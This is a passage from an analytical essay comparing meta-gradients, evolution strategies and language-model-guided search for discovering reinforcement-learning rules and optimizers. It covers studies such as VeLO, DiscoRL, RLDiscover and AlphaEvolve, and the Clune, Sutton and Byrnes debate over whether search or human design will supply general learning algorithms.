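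These experiments all adjusted the weights of a single network rather than searching for a learning rule, so each trial required only running that network, not training a new one. Each trial in a search for learning rules takes much more computation, but the rule may have far fewer weights than a network, and calculating the gradient is much less reliable.

### Differentiating through training

Each update a learner makes depends on the learning rule and on the results of any earlier updates. To calculate a meta-gradient, which measures how the final score depends on the rule, the computer works backward from the last update to the first, multiplying by another factor at each step. If the factors are mostly above 1, the product explodes, and if they are mostly below 1, it vanishes.

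The curve 4(w − 3)² from the earlier example shows how fast this happens. A gradient step of size η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 8η, so a learner that starts 3 away has 3 × |1 − 8η|ᵀ left after T steps. The slope of that distance with respect to η has magnitude 24T × |1 − 8η|ᵀ⁻¹. With η = 0.4, this magnitude is about 2,800 after five steps and 7 × 10¹⁹ after 50. With η = 0.1, it is about 7 × 10⁻³² after 50 steps. Both slopes point the right way, but neither gives a sensible size for the next change to η.

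Training a neural network is more complicated, because a tiny change to an early update can greatly change the rest of training. The calculated slope then holds only for extremely small changes to the rule, and may be unrelated to the effect of a change large enough to be useful. *Gradients Are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes this failure in learned optimizers, simulated physics and networks that process long sequences.

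The usual remedy is to differentiate through only a few updates at a time. As Goldie and colleagues note, this controls the exploding and vanishing gradients but biases the result. For example, an RL agent that tries unfamiliar actions often loses reward at first and gains much more later. If the calculation stops after 20 updates, it may include the loss and miss the gain, so the outer loop changes the rule to make the agent explore less. Using more samples doesn't remove this bias, because the calculation stops too early in every sample.

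Evolution strategies need only the score at the end of training. If scores always lie between 0 and 1, the noise in the gradient estimate has a limit that doesn't depend on whether training took ten updates or a million, although a longer run takes more compute.

Evolution strategies also cope with scores that jump. Suppose a rule scores 1 if the learner on 4(w − 3)² finishes within 0.1 of the answer after five steps, and 0 otherwise. The learner succeeds when the step size is between about 0.06 and 0.19. At a step size of 0.3, the score and its slope are both 0, so a meta-gradient gives no direction. With σ = 0.1, about one random change in eight lands in the successful range, and only those trials score, so the evolution strategies' estimate points toward smaller steps. This works because evolution strategies follow the slope of the average score over nearby step sizes. If no trial had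 landed in the successful range, they would have had no direction either.

Goldie and colleagues cite evidence from Jackson and others (2024) that evolution often finds better RL algorithms than meta-gradients do. Jackson and others let the learned rule depend on how much of an agent's training had passed. Evolution strategies found rules that changed their behavior over the agent's lifetime, but meta-gradients did not. The meta-gradients may have covered too short a period to reward behavior that paid off only much later.

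### VeLO

Evolution strategies suit learned optimizers, because these optimizers have to work over an entire training run. The largest attempt of this kind was VeLO, a small neural network that does the job of an optimizer like AdamW or Lion. Metz, Harrison and colleagues presented it in 2022, after training it with evolution strategies on a wide variety of tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months. They reported strong performance without tuning, since VeLO adjusted itself to each problem.

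In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. They found that VeLO had an important setting that did need tuning for each problem. It reduced training error no faster than competing optimizers, and its final solutions were not reliably better.

VeLO showed that evolution strategies can train a working optimizer over long runs. The re-test casts doubt on whether that result justified the compute, especially compared with Lion. Lion's search took about 3,000 chip-days, a fortieth of VeLO's total, although the chips may not be equivalent.

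Later work suggests that much of the compute used to train VeLO was unnecessary. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) changed the optimizer's design and training procedure. They reported that 24 GPU-hours of training were enough for it to beat tuned standard optimizers on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks. They ran those tests themselves, so the result needs an independent check like the one VeLO received.

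### From LPG to DiscoRL

The strongest published result for a learned RL rule came from meta-gradients. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind introduced its forerunner, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), in 2020. An LPG agent outputs probabilities for its actions and a list of predictions with no fixed meaning. The learned rule takes as input the agent's rewards, the probabilities of the actions it took and its predictions for successive situations, and computes how to update the agent. Oh's team trained the rule on simple tasks such as grid worlds, and the resulting rule could also train agents on Atari games.

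Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published a much larger version, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. Each agent again outputs action probabilities and predictions without a fixed meaning. A second neural network, the meta-network, contains the learning rule. The search works as follows:

1. Many agents play at the same time, each in its own environment. They all learn with the same meta-network, which starts with random weights.
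2. The meta-network reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and it sets targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The agent's weights then change to bring its outputs closer to those targets.
3. The computer measures how well the agents perform after several updates and works backward through 20 updates to find how the meta-network's weights affected the result.
4. It combines these meta-gradients from all the agents and adjusts the meta-network.

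New agents replace those that finish training, but the meta-network continues to improve. When the search ends, the meta-network's weights stop changing, and it can train new agents from scratch.

DiscoRL uses a population of agents, but it improves their learning rule by gradient descent, not evolutionary search. All the agents share one rule, so there are no competing rules to select from. Descriptions of DiscoRL sometimes wrongly say that it "evolved" its rules.

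The first full-scale rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. New agents trained with it scored 13.86 on those games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. This score averages the middle half of the results, so that a few extreme games don't dominate it. Oh and colleagues report that it beat existing RL rules. Because these games had shaped the rule, tests on other games are better evidence of generality. Disco57 performed well on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, even though its agents there had different observations and actions from those in Atari.

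The choice of environments again mattered a great deal. Oh and colleagues added ProcGen and a set of 3D tasks to the Atari games, making 103 environments in total. The resulting rule, Disco103, was more general. The team tested it on games not used in the search, including the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A rule discovered on 57 grid worlds like LPG's was much worse than Disco57, although the number of environments was the same.

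The search used surprisingly little experience. The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in all. An agent's lifetime during the search could be as long as 200 million steps, so this equals only three of the longest lifetimes per game. An evolutionary search that scored 30 altered rules over full lifetimes would use ten times as much before its first update to the rule. Meta-gradients need much less experience because they can improve the rule many times while the same agents are still learning.

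Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores. That is about 170 core-months, a small fraction of VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months, but RL agents and optimizers differ too much for these totals to show which method needs less compute.

The designers also had each agent learn a value function, an estimate of future reward whose meaning they fixed in advance, alongside its open-ended predictions, so the search did not have to discover that predicting reward is useful. They also gave the meta-network predictions from later steps, which allows bootstrapping, as in temporal-difference learning. The search still had to find what else to predict, and Oh and colleagues found that some of the new predictions anticipated large rewards and changes in how random the agent's choices would be. Byrnes's objection that people supply most of a learner applies here too,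 but the meta-network contributes far more than the formula that Co-Reyes and Miao evolved.

### Independent tests of DiscoRL

The team released its code and the weights of Disco103, so others could test it. Gaspard reused the search procedure, with far less computation, to test whether randomly generated games could replace human-designed ones. In each game, a random neural network determined how the situation changed. Half of the reward depended on copying a hidden random strategy and half on the resulting situation. Gaspard kept 16 games on which a standard algorithm could learn more than simple repeated actions, and trained a new meta-network on them for 225 million steps.

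The new rule did better than its untrained starting point on all 26 games in the tests, which included four held-out random games and six designed by people. This supports the basic claim that meta-gradients can turn a random network into a useful learning rule, although Gaspard ran the search only once. The table gives average scores on the human-designed games after four million steps of training, with higher numbers better:

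| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

The hand-designed DQN beat GREMLIN on every game and Disco103 on four of the six. Disco103's developers had used large networks that learned from images over much longer runs, whereas Gaspard's agents were small and, on the Atari games, read the console's memory directly. The results therefore don't contradict the benchmark scores in *Nature*, but they show that Disco103 doesn't always outperform older algorithms.

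Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, looked for the causes of Disco103's behavior on small tasks. In Catch, where the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling object, Luo reversed the controls partway through training. DQN did slightly better than Disco103 after the change when both had equal-sized stores of past experience, and its lead grew when Luo emptied DQN's store at the moment of the change. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN when DQN was learning from a larger store, most of it from before the change. On a test of exploration, Disco103 got no further than DQN or A2C, another hand-designed algorithm.

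Luo also found that Disco103 could learn Catch even when the rewards were a thousand times smaller or larger than usual. It did so with a memory that the meta-network carries from one update to the next. When Luo kept resetting this memory to zero, learning failed with the smaller rewards. The search had apparently produced a rule that adjusts to the size of the rewards, something people often handle with a separate correction.

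Neither study shows how Disco103 performs alongside other learners. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, when an agent's partners are also learning. The two methods responded differently to partners that adapt, and neither a wider network nor better settings removed the difference. Tuning barely changed Disco103's results, which suggests that its behavior in teams comes from the rule itself. The search that produced Disco103 used only single-agent environments, so it did not optimize the rule for partners that change.

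### Which method suits which search?

The length of the inner loop matters most. Meta-gradients work well when a few updates are enough to show whether a change to the rule helped, or when a value function can estimate the reward over the rest of the agent's life. Evolution strategies are better suited to finding features whose benefit appears only at the end of training, such as a good schedule for reducing the step size, but every trial has to run until that benefit appears.

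Meta-gradients have an advantage when a learning rule has many weights, but the number of weights alone is a poor guide to which method will work better. The language-model experiments suggest that evolution strategies can handle billions of weights if most changes to the weights barely affect the score. However, pretraining from scratch needed populations of up to a million for the best results, and evolving a randomly initialized learning rule may be more like pretraining than fine-tuning. People can avoid much of this difficulty by evolving a small rule or starting from one that already works.

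Gradient descent may have no useful gradient to follow if the score jumps, or if part of the learner uses whole numbers or ordinary program code. Training can also be so sensitive to small changes that a gradient exists but is misleading. Evolution strategies can reduce both problems by averaging over many trials, provided that some trials score better than others. When training is short and smooth, this averaging brings little benefit, and meta-gradients reach the same result with much less computation.

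Parallel hardware reduces the time evolution strategies take, but not the total computation. Each machine can train a learner separately and send back a single score, and the other machines can recreate its random changes from a shared seed number. Meta-gradients require more memory and communication, because the intermediate stages of every update being differentiated through have to be stored or recomputed. Oh and colleagues needed several techniques to do this for hundreds of agents at once. With thousands of machines and slow connections between them, evolution strategies could finish first even if they used many times as much computation.

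## What changes when a language model proposes the variations?

Random mutation changes code without regard to what the code does, so most of its changes are useless. A language model trained on code and research papers can propose changes that an experienced programmer might try. Searches that use one can improve a working algorithm after evaluating a few hundred candidates, whereas Co-Reyes and Miao evaluated about 20,000. However, it is harder to tell whether a good result comes from the search or from the literature the model learned from.

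### How the loop works

FunSearch, published in 2024, used this approach to make discoveries in mathematics. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, extended it to larger programs and practical optimization problems. ShinkaEvolve added ways to get results from fewer trials.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) divides AlphaEvolve into a generator, which is a language model that alters programs, and an evaluator that scores them. The main difference from AutoML-Zero's search is that a language model changes the parent program. The model receives the code of a parent, usually a high-scoring one, with an instruction to improve the score, and writes a changed program. If that program works and scores well enough, it joins the database of possible parents.

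The language model does not influence the scoring, so a program with a convincing explanation but a poor score leaves few or no descendants.

The database also has to stay varied, or the descendants of one early success could fill it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two methods for this. One divides the programs among islands, which are separate populations that evolve side by side. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short program and the best long one.

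People still decide what to search for. Users of AlphaEvolve write a description of the problem and usually a simple starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that best guided the system to valid solutions.

### Why fewer changes are useless

Suppose a learner would improve if it divided each error by a running average of recent errors. Its program has to create the average, update it after every error and divide by it, and none of these changes helps without the other two. If random mutation makes each change once in 1,000 attempts, it makes all three together about once in a billion. A language model can write all three at once, because running averages are common in the code it learned from.

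RL programs are especially easy to break. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) note in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* that the programs' parts depend on one another so closely that even a small edit can make training fail. They therefore doubt that unguided mutation could reliably produce working update rules.

Language models also seem to propose duplicates less often. In Co-Reyes and Miao's search, about 70% of proposals duplicated an earlier candidate. In Li and colleagues' locomotion searches with RLDiscover, the share never exceeded 30%, but the comparison is rough because their check caught only programs with the same structure.

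### Comparison with evolved networks and formulas

Goldie and colleagues compared language-model proposals with two other ways of finding parts of an RL algorithm: evolving a neural network with evolution strategies, and symbolic distillation, which finds a short formula that imitates the evolved network. They left out direct evolution of formulas because it would have taken too much computation. They gave their language model, o3-mini, a hand-designed algorithm to start from and the scores of its earlier proposals.

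They tried this on a rule that limits how far each update can change an agent's behavior, and on several optimizers:

| Component | Inputs | Better in training environments | Better in new environments | Distilled formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on updates | 7 | Evolved network | Language model | About as good as the network |
| Simple optimizer | 8 | Language model | Language model | Poor |
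| OPEN optimizer, no memory | 20 | Evolved network | Evolved network | Failed |
| OPEN optimizer, with memory | 20 | Evolved network | Language model | Not tried |

The language model did well when it had few inputs to interpret and a good algorithm to start from. With the 20 inputs of OPEN, which include measures such as how inactive a neuron has become, many of its proposals produced errors. It succeeded with the second version of OPEN but discovered little, because its best proposal was very similar to Adam, the standard optimizer it started from. Its optimizers also used a step size tuned separately for each environment, which gave them an advantage on unfamiliar ones. Learned Policy Gradient, the forerunner of DiscoRL, had no obvious hand-designed equivalent for the language model to start from, so Goldie and colleagues could not try the model on it.

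Searches with language models typically evaluate tens of algorithms, compared with thousands for symbolic evolution. Distilling an evolved network needs no further runs in the environment, but evolving the network first takes many runs. The language model's code was also the easiest to read. The distilled formulas contained many unexplained constants, and the networks were almost impossible to interpret.

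Goldie and colleagues ran each search once, and newer language models might handle the complicated inputs better. Still, their results show that a readable algorithm can transfer better than a network that scores higher in training. The formulas were also readable but generally did not transfer better, so readability alone doesn't explain the advantage.

### RLDiscover

RLDiscover, from October 2026, applies the loop to DQN, PPO and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic, a common method for controlling simulated robots). Li and colleagues divided each algorithm into five components:

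- the encoding of what the agent observes
- the target for its estimates of future reward
- the loss that measures errors in those estimates
- the loss that adjusts its choice of actions
- a bonus reward for exploration

At first, the language model rewrites one component at a time. The system makes more attempts on components where changes have helped, and it stops changing a component when several batches in a row bring gains of less than 2%. It then combines the best versions and lets the model change any combination of components at once. The model's later prompts include short notes on what distinguished the best programs.

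Testing happens in three stages. These are the averages for searches on locomotion tasks:

| Stage | Programs tested | Training steps | Random seeds | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 230 | 50,000 | 1 | 37 |
| Second | about 18 | 200,000 | 2 | 21 |
| Third | 5 | 1 million | 3 | 29 |

This cut the search from an estimated 1,330 GPU-hours to about 87. The second stage ranked programs much as full training did, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean identical rankings). The evidence for the first stage is weaker, because much of its correlation came from differences between tasks rather than between programs.

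Average scores rose on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. Li and colleagues then repeated nine of the SAC searches, starting from strong open-source code instead of their own:

| Starting code | Tasks | Tasks improved | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own SAC | 17 | 17 | 39.8% |
| Their own PPO | 5 | 5 | 83.6% |
| Their own DQN | 4 | 4 | 32.1% |
| Open-source SAC | 9 | 9 | 2.6% |

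Much of the improvement came from fixing a weak starting point. On HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged robot runs, evolution raised the score of the paper's own version of SAC from 5,094 to 9,054. The open-source version started at 11,002, and evolution raised it only to 11,065.

The scores also varied widely between the three random seeds. In a task where a robot arm opens a door, the evolved program scored 381, 4,482 and 4,437, while the original scored 3,621, 3,445 and 1,652. The evolved program's average was 6.7% higher, but its worst run was much worse. Six of the nine gains over open-source code were smaller than the combined spread of the runs. Still, if evolution had achieved nothing and each result were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the chance of nine gains out of nine would be 1 in 512. Most of these scores also came from fresh training runs rather than the runs used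 to select the winner, so a small real improvement is likely.

The largest gain, a factor of 363, was on a task where the arm pushes an object. All the winning programs for robot-arm tasks converted the observations into geometric features suited to the task, such as distances, and most added rewards for progress. These additions can make a task much easier, but they are knowledge about that task rather than a general way to learn. The winning programs resemble the AutoML-Zero programs that stored the answer to a single task, although the robot-arm agents still had to train.

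Other changes were more general. Li and colleagues ran four programs, each on eight locomotion tasks it had not evolved on. Two improved performance on seven tasks, one on six, and one on only two. The last program changed its behavior at fixed step counts, and a later search replaced it with a better one.

In separate searches, the winning programs for 24 of the 26 combinations replaced the squared error with a loss that limits the influence of large errors. With a squared loss, an error of 10 changes the estimate ten times as strongly as an error of 1. With the Huber loss, a common alternative, both have the same influence if the threshold is 1. Limiting the influence of large errors helps when the targets are unreliable estimates. The agreement between searches suggests that the change is useful, but the searches were not fully independent, because they shared a mutation procedure and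 the language model could already have learned about the Huber loss.

Readable code made it possible to check what the winning programs did. In three of the four DQN programs, the change described as the main one in the language model's comments was in code that never ran. In one PPO program, a term that normally encourages varied actions had the wrong sign and discouraged them, but the program still beat its starting point. A plausible explanation from the model is therefore not good evidence of why an algorithm works.

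### Learning rules for poker

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve on algorithms for games with hidden information. One was counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which improves a strategy over many rounds. For each action, CFR adds up the regret, which is how much better the action would have done than the current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If three actions have total regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the next strategy plays the first 75% of the time, the second 25% and the third never. The final strategy is an average over the rounds.

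The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could rewrite how CFR accumulates regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies. Fitness was low exploitability after 1,000 rounds of four small games. Exploitability measures how much players could gain by switching to the best reply. The evolved algorithm had the lowest exploitability in 15 of 18 games when compared with seven human-designed versions of CFR. The search had not used 14 of the 18 games.

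The DeepMind team then removed pieces of the algorithm to see which ones mattered. Three did:

- It leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average, so early mistakes don't affect the final strategy.
- It forgets negative regrets quickly. At round 500 it keeps about 35% of a negative total from the previous round but more than 99.9% of a positive one, so an action that once did badly soon gets another chance.
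- It adjusts the strategy in anticipation of the next round's regrets.

A simplified version with only these three changes was typically about six times as exploitable as the full algorithm on the four training games, but about 24% less exploitable on the other 14. The extra code had mostly fitted the training games. The team used results from all 18 games to decide what to keep, so the other 14 were no longer a fully independent test of the simplified version. The 500-round delay is half the length of the tests and might work less well in shorter or longer runs.

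A second search followed the same pattern. It worked on a method that builds up a collection of strategies and trains new ones against it, and the simplified version was about 13% less exploitable on new games than the evolved one. The team ran AlphaEvolve only once for the reported algorithms. They concluded that it works best as a source of proposals for people to test and simplify.

### Banning the usual mechanisms

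A language model asked for a better RL algorithm may return a variation on a famous one. To discourage this, Sygkounas and colleagues banned value targets built from later estimates, temporal-difference learning, and the usual split between a part that chooses actions and a part that evaluates them. They ran two searches with GPT-5.2 and two with Claude 4.5 Opus. They tested each candidate by training agents in five environments with five seeds each. One generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so ten generations would take about 1,200 GPU-hours.

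The best rules came from the GPT-5.2 searches. Both learn a model of how the environment responds to actions and use it to look a few steps ahead. CG-FPD trains the agent to imitate the resulting plans, while DF-CWP-CP adjusts the agent by calculating gradients through the predicted steps. The table compares them with the best of four standard algorithms in six of the ten test environments, with higher scores better:

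| Environment | Best standard algorithm | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 95.0 (PPO) | 247.5 | 219.8 |
| MountainCar | −128.1 (PPO) | −105.8 | −108.7 |
| LunarLander | 250.1 (DQN) | 241.2 | 260.6 |
| Acrobot | −61.9 (DQN) | −90.6 | −78.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,988.5 (SAC) | 2,407.9 | 2,103.8 |
| Walker2d | 4,595.3 (SAC) | 1,603.8 | 1,297.6 |

The evolved rules are competitive in several environments, including some that the search did not use, but they are far behind SAC on the two running and walking tasks. The rules were tuned separately for each environment, and their scores are the peak from each training run. Performance often fell before the run ended.

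Sygkounas and colleagues later added one of the banned mechanisms, an estimate of long-term value, to CG-FPD. This lowered its best scores in all three environments they tested but made its results more consistent. The ban had therefore not simply produced a rule with a missing part. But Sygkounas and colleagues describe both rules as "novel recombinations of existing reinforcement-learning mechanisms" rather than fundamentally new forms of update.

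### Is this discovery or recombination?

The other results are open to the same objection. RLDiscover's repeated findings include the Huber loss, which the DQN literature already used, and a way of compressing large observations that the earlier system DreamerV3 used. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that certain combinations and schedules are new. The simplified CFR algorithm likewise builds on two published versions of CFR, and DeepMind's team presents the particular combination as its contribution.

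A new combination can still be valuable. People also improved CFR by adjusting earlier versions, and the results counted as progress without a new kind of mathematics. The objection matters more for the argument from evolution. Natural selection had no library of earlier solutions, so a search that relies on human research is weak evidence of what variation and selection could achieve without it. AutoML-Zero is better evidence, even though its learners were much simpler, because its mutations did not draw on any papers.

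Three kinds of experiment could help to separate discovery from recombination:

- Researchers could train a language model only on text from before an important idea appeared, then check whether the search finds it. A model limited to text from before 1980, for example, could search for modern RL methods.
- They could ask the same model for many algorithms without showing it any scores. If the winning mechanism appears just as often, the model probably supplied it from memory.
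- They could use problems where every published method fails, and have specialists check the successful programs against the literature.

None of the studies described here ran the first experiment. It would be difficult, because a model trained on much less text might also be a worse programmer, and failure would then not show that the search could not find the idea. The ban on standard mechanisms is a step towards the third experiment, but it left many other published ideas available.

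### What does the evolutionary part add?

If the language model contributes most of the ideas, it might do just as well without a population. The most direct test comes from Zhang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *EVOM*, although they evolved the structure of an agent's neural networks rather than its learning rule. The search kept 16 designs for 20 generations, and PPO trained each one. For comparison, the same language model proposed designs without selection, mutation or crossover. The table shows average scores, with standard deviations, after full training of the final designs:

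| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed network | 2,517 ± 366 | 1,691 ± 495 |
| Independent proposals | 988 ± 3 | 3,613 ± 1,953 |
| Evolution with 16 designs | 4,652 ± 747 | 5,381 ± 1,358 |
| The same, mutation only | 2,375 ± 1,290 | 3,456 ± 2,031 |
| The same, crossover only | 4,521 ± 487 | 4,185 ± 906 |
| Evolution with 8 designs | 2,236 ± 972 | 2,341 ± 1,380 |
| Evolution with 32 designs | 2,988 ± 1,083 | 2,798 ± 304 |

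Evolution clearly beat independent proposals on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. On HalfCheetah, the spreads of results overlapped, and three of the five evolutionary versions did worse on average than independent proposals. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many designs the independent search tried, so it may not have had an equal chance. Their results suggest that building on earlier designs can help, but the benefit depends heavily on the settings.

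Crossover contributed more here than in AutoML-Zero. A language model can combine the ideas in two programs instead of cutting and joining their code. The choice of parents also affected Sygkounas and colleagues' searches. Fitness reached 0.65 to 0.69 when they chose the second parent for a mix of high score and difference from the first, but only about 0.50 and 0.56 at the two extreme settings of that mix.

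RLDiscover's own tests don't show how much the population contributes, because every version tested kept some form of evolutionary search. Li and colleagues ran 144 searches to compare the full method with five simpler versions. The full method averaged 0.731 on a common scale and the simpler versions averaged 0.687 to 0.704, but none of the differences was statistically significant. One of the simpler versions fully trained only 13 to 43 candidates, depending on the algorithm, and still averaged 0.700. When a language model writes the candidates, testing a few carefully may therefore work almost as well as testing hundreds quickly.

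The design of the search can also matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces an open-source system of the same name and reports that the system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched settings and budgets. The comparison comes from CodeEvolve's developers, and it doesn't show what would happen without evolution, because all three systems are evolutionary.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jeff Clune and others presented in 2025, applies the loop to the coding agent that writes the changes. The agent edits its own tools and instructions, while the underlying language model stays the same. The system keeps an archive of earlier agents, so it can return to one that looked unpromising at first. Reportedly, its success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%, and it outperformed a version without this open-ended exploration. This is evidence that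 an archive can help, but the search improved a coding agent rather than a rule for training networks.

An agent can also repeatedly edit and test a single program, with no population. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the speed-up its models achieved on the company's own code-optimization task had risen from about 3 times to about 52 times, so large gains evidently don't always require a population. But speeding up code is easier than finding a learning rule, because a short run can usually show whether the new code is faster. An RL algorithm may need many long runs to show whether it is better, and keeping several candidates prevents the search from depending entirely on one lucky score.

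## Will people, an outer search or ordinary training supply the learning algorithm?

A general learning algorithm could arise in three ways. People could write it, as they wrote backpropagation and temporal-difference learning. An outer search could find it. Or it could form inside a network trained for another purpose, such as predicting text. Defenders of the three routes disagree mainly about how complicated such an algorithm is and how much computation it takes to test one.

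### Clune's case for search

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) divides AI research into two paths. On the manual path, which he thinks most researchers follow without saying so, people discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and later assemble them. His partial list of possible blocks has dozens of entries, including attention, planning, memory and curiosity. At the time, the most ambitious attempts to combine such blocks had used about six to thirteen.

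Assembling the blocks is hard because a block that works well with some blocks may work badly with others. A system of 30 blocks, each with three possible versions, would have about 2×10¹⁴ combinations. Clune suspects the work would need a large team for years, something like the Apollo program, whereas scientists are rewarded for working in small teams and publishing often.

His alternative is the AI-generating algorithm, which would learn all the blocks itself. He gives two main reasons to think it could work. The first is that learned parts have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. In computer vision, programmers first wrote whole systems by hand, then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012, networks learned the detectors too and performed better. The second reason is that natural evolution has already produced general intelligence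 this way.

Clune thinks researchers would have to automate three things:

- **Architectures**, meaning how a network's parts connect. When he wrote, automated searches had already found designs that beat the best human ones on two standard image benchmarks.
- **Learning algorithms.** Some methods keep gradient descent and search for starting weights from which it learns quickly. Others train a network so that its changing internal activity does the learning, with no change to its weights.
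- **Environments**, including the order in which a learner meets them.

He considers the third the hardest and the least studied. Rewarding intelligence directly would not help at the start, because every bacterium would get the same score on an IQ test. He prefers open-ended systems such as POET, in which intelligence is not the goal. His group also trained a network to invent training data for another network. A person would not recognize anything in the invented images, but the second network learned to read handwritten digits from them four times faster than from real ones.

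The vision example supports only part of this argument. Networks learned the detectors, but people still wrote the training rule and the basic design. Expecting a search to replace those too is an extrapolation. Evolution shows that this is possible, but not that anyone has enough computing power to do it, as the evolution anchor makes clear. Clune was very unsure. He thought search was somewhat more likely to produce general AI first, but he expected the manual path to give better systems in the near to middle term.

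### Which side does the Bitter Lesson support?

Clune also appeals to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computation eventually work best. He argues that researchers repeatedly build their knowledge of a problem into their systems, which helps at first, but progress then stalls and a simpler method with more computation outperforms those systems.

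A program that searched deeply through possible moves beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. A similar pattern followed in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton writes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and recommends that researchers "build in only the meta-methods" that can capture the world's complexity.

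In the comments on *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Gwern Branwen complained that Steven Byrnes had not dealt with the Bitter Lesson. Byrnes replied that it is an argument against hand-coding facts about the world, such as the value of a chess queen, not against writing learning algorithms. He pointed out that people wrote every successful learning algorithm in Sutton's examples. People also invented the transformer, which few researchers would call a step in the wrong direction.

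Byrnes has the better reading of Sutton's essay. The "search" in Sutton's chess example is over moves, not over learning algorithms, and he wants machines to discover for themselves the complexity of space, objects and other agents. Sutton even allows that modern vision networks keep a few built-in ideas, such as convolution.

But someone could still extend Sutton's reasoning to learning algorithms. If the best one is too complicated for people to work out, a hand-written one is another piece of human knowledge that will eventually hold progress back. If it is simple, people can write it and spend the computation on training. The history doesn't show which is true, because more computation helps both approaches. With a fixed amount of computation, though, a laboratory that tests 1,000 learning algorithms can give each only a thousandth of the training that a single algorithm would receive.

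### What would count as repeating evolution?

Byrnes wrote his post in 2021 against the idea that people will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as evolution produced the brain. He requires three things of a true analogy:

1. People run an outer algorithm that automatically searches for an inner one.
2. The outer algorithm does most of the design. The inner algorithm might contain reinforcement learning and tree search, for instance, without its programmers having any idea that it does.
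3. The inner algorithm is intelligent without the outer one. A person who hears a hard question doesn't have to wait for several generations of descendants to answer it.

He expects that AGI could meet any two of these conditions but not all three. He finds it quite plausible that the second will fail, meaning that people write the algorithm and a search only adjusts its settings. He finds it likely that the third will fail, meaning that the system keeps learning while people use it.

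In his own comparison, the human genome corresponds to the program's source code, a childhood to a training run, and an adult to the trained system. Engineers, rather than an evolutionary search, do the work that evolution did.

This makes his claim narrower than it first appears. Lion and DQNReg don't contradict it, because each search changed one part of a learner that people had designed and could still explain. A counterexample would have to be a learner whose main workings came from a search.

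### The record of invention

Byrnes's first argument is historical. Engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics, built machines and tested them. They did not breed generations of flying machines. People developed walking robots and devices that imitate photosynthesis the same way. He argued that learning algorithms had the same history, since people had invented and understood all the well-known ones.

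One commenter objected that machine learning, unlike aviation, already depends on enormous automated searches. The commenter argued that training a network is such a search, and that the abilities of trained networks had changed greatly while the training methods had changed little. Byrnes accepted that historical comparisons "only go so far" but added that the training methods had improved too.

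He explained the pattern by arguing that automated design works best for programs that are quick to run but too complicated to write by hand. A computer can run an image classifier thousands of times a second, for example, but nobody could write down every detail needed to recognize the shape of a truck. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer but rest on a few simple principles, such as gradient descent or the assumption that things seen once will probably appear again.

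The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the learning algorithms are simple. Byrnes expects AGI to need several modules that do different kinds of calculation, as he thinks the brain does. Clune also sees the brain as having many different modules, and he concludes that designing such a system by hand would be daunting. Byrnes answers that the modules share a few principles. By his own guess, specifying how the regions of the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) connect might take hundreds or a few thousand bits, not millions. People could supply those bits by studying anatomy, by guessing or by running a modest search.

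DiscoRL's learning rule, which an outer loop produced, is the closest thing so far to the counterexample that Byrnes had not seen as of 2021. It is only a partial counterexample, because people still designed the rest of the agent.

### How slow is the outer loop?

Each trial in a search for a general learner has to last long enough to show whether the learner is any good. People take years to build a common-sense understanding of the world. Byrnes thinks an early AGI algorithm, which would barely work, would need at least weeks or months per run and perhaps more than a year. At that rate, an automated search that made one change at a time would take decades, and he can't imagine programmers waiting for it. He expects them to look at each result, form a hypothesis and fix the code themselves.

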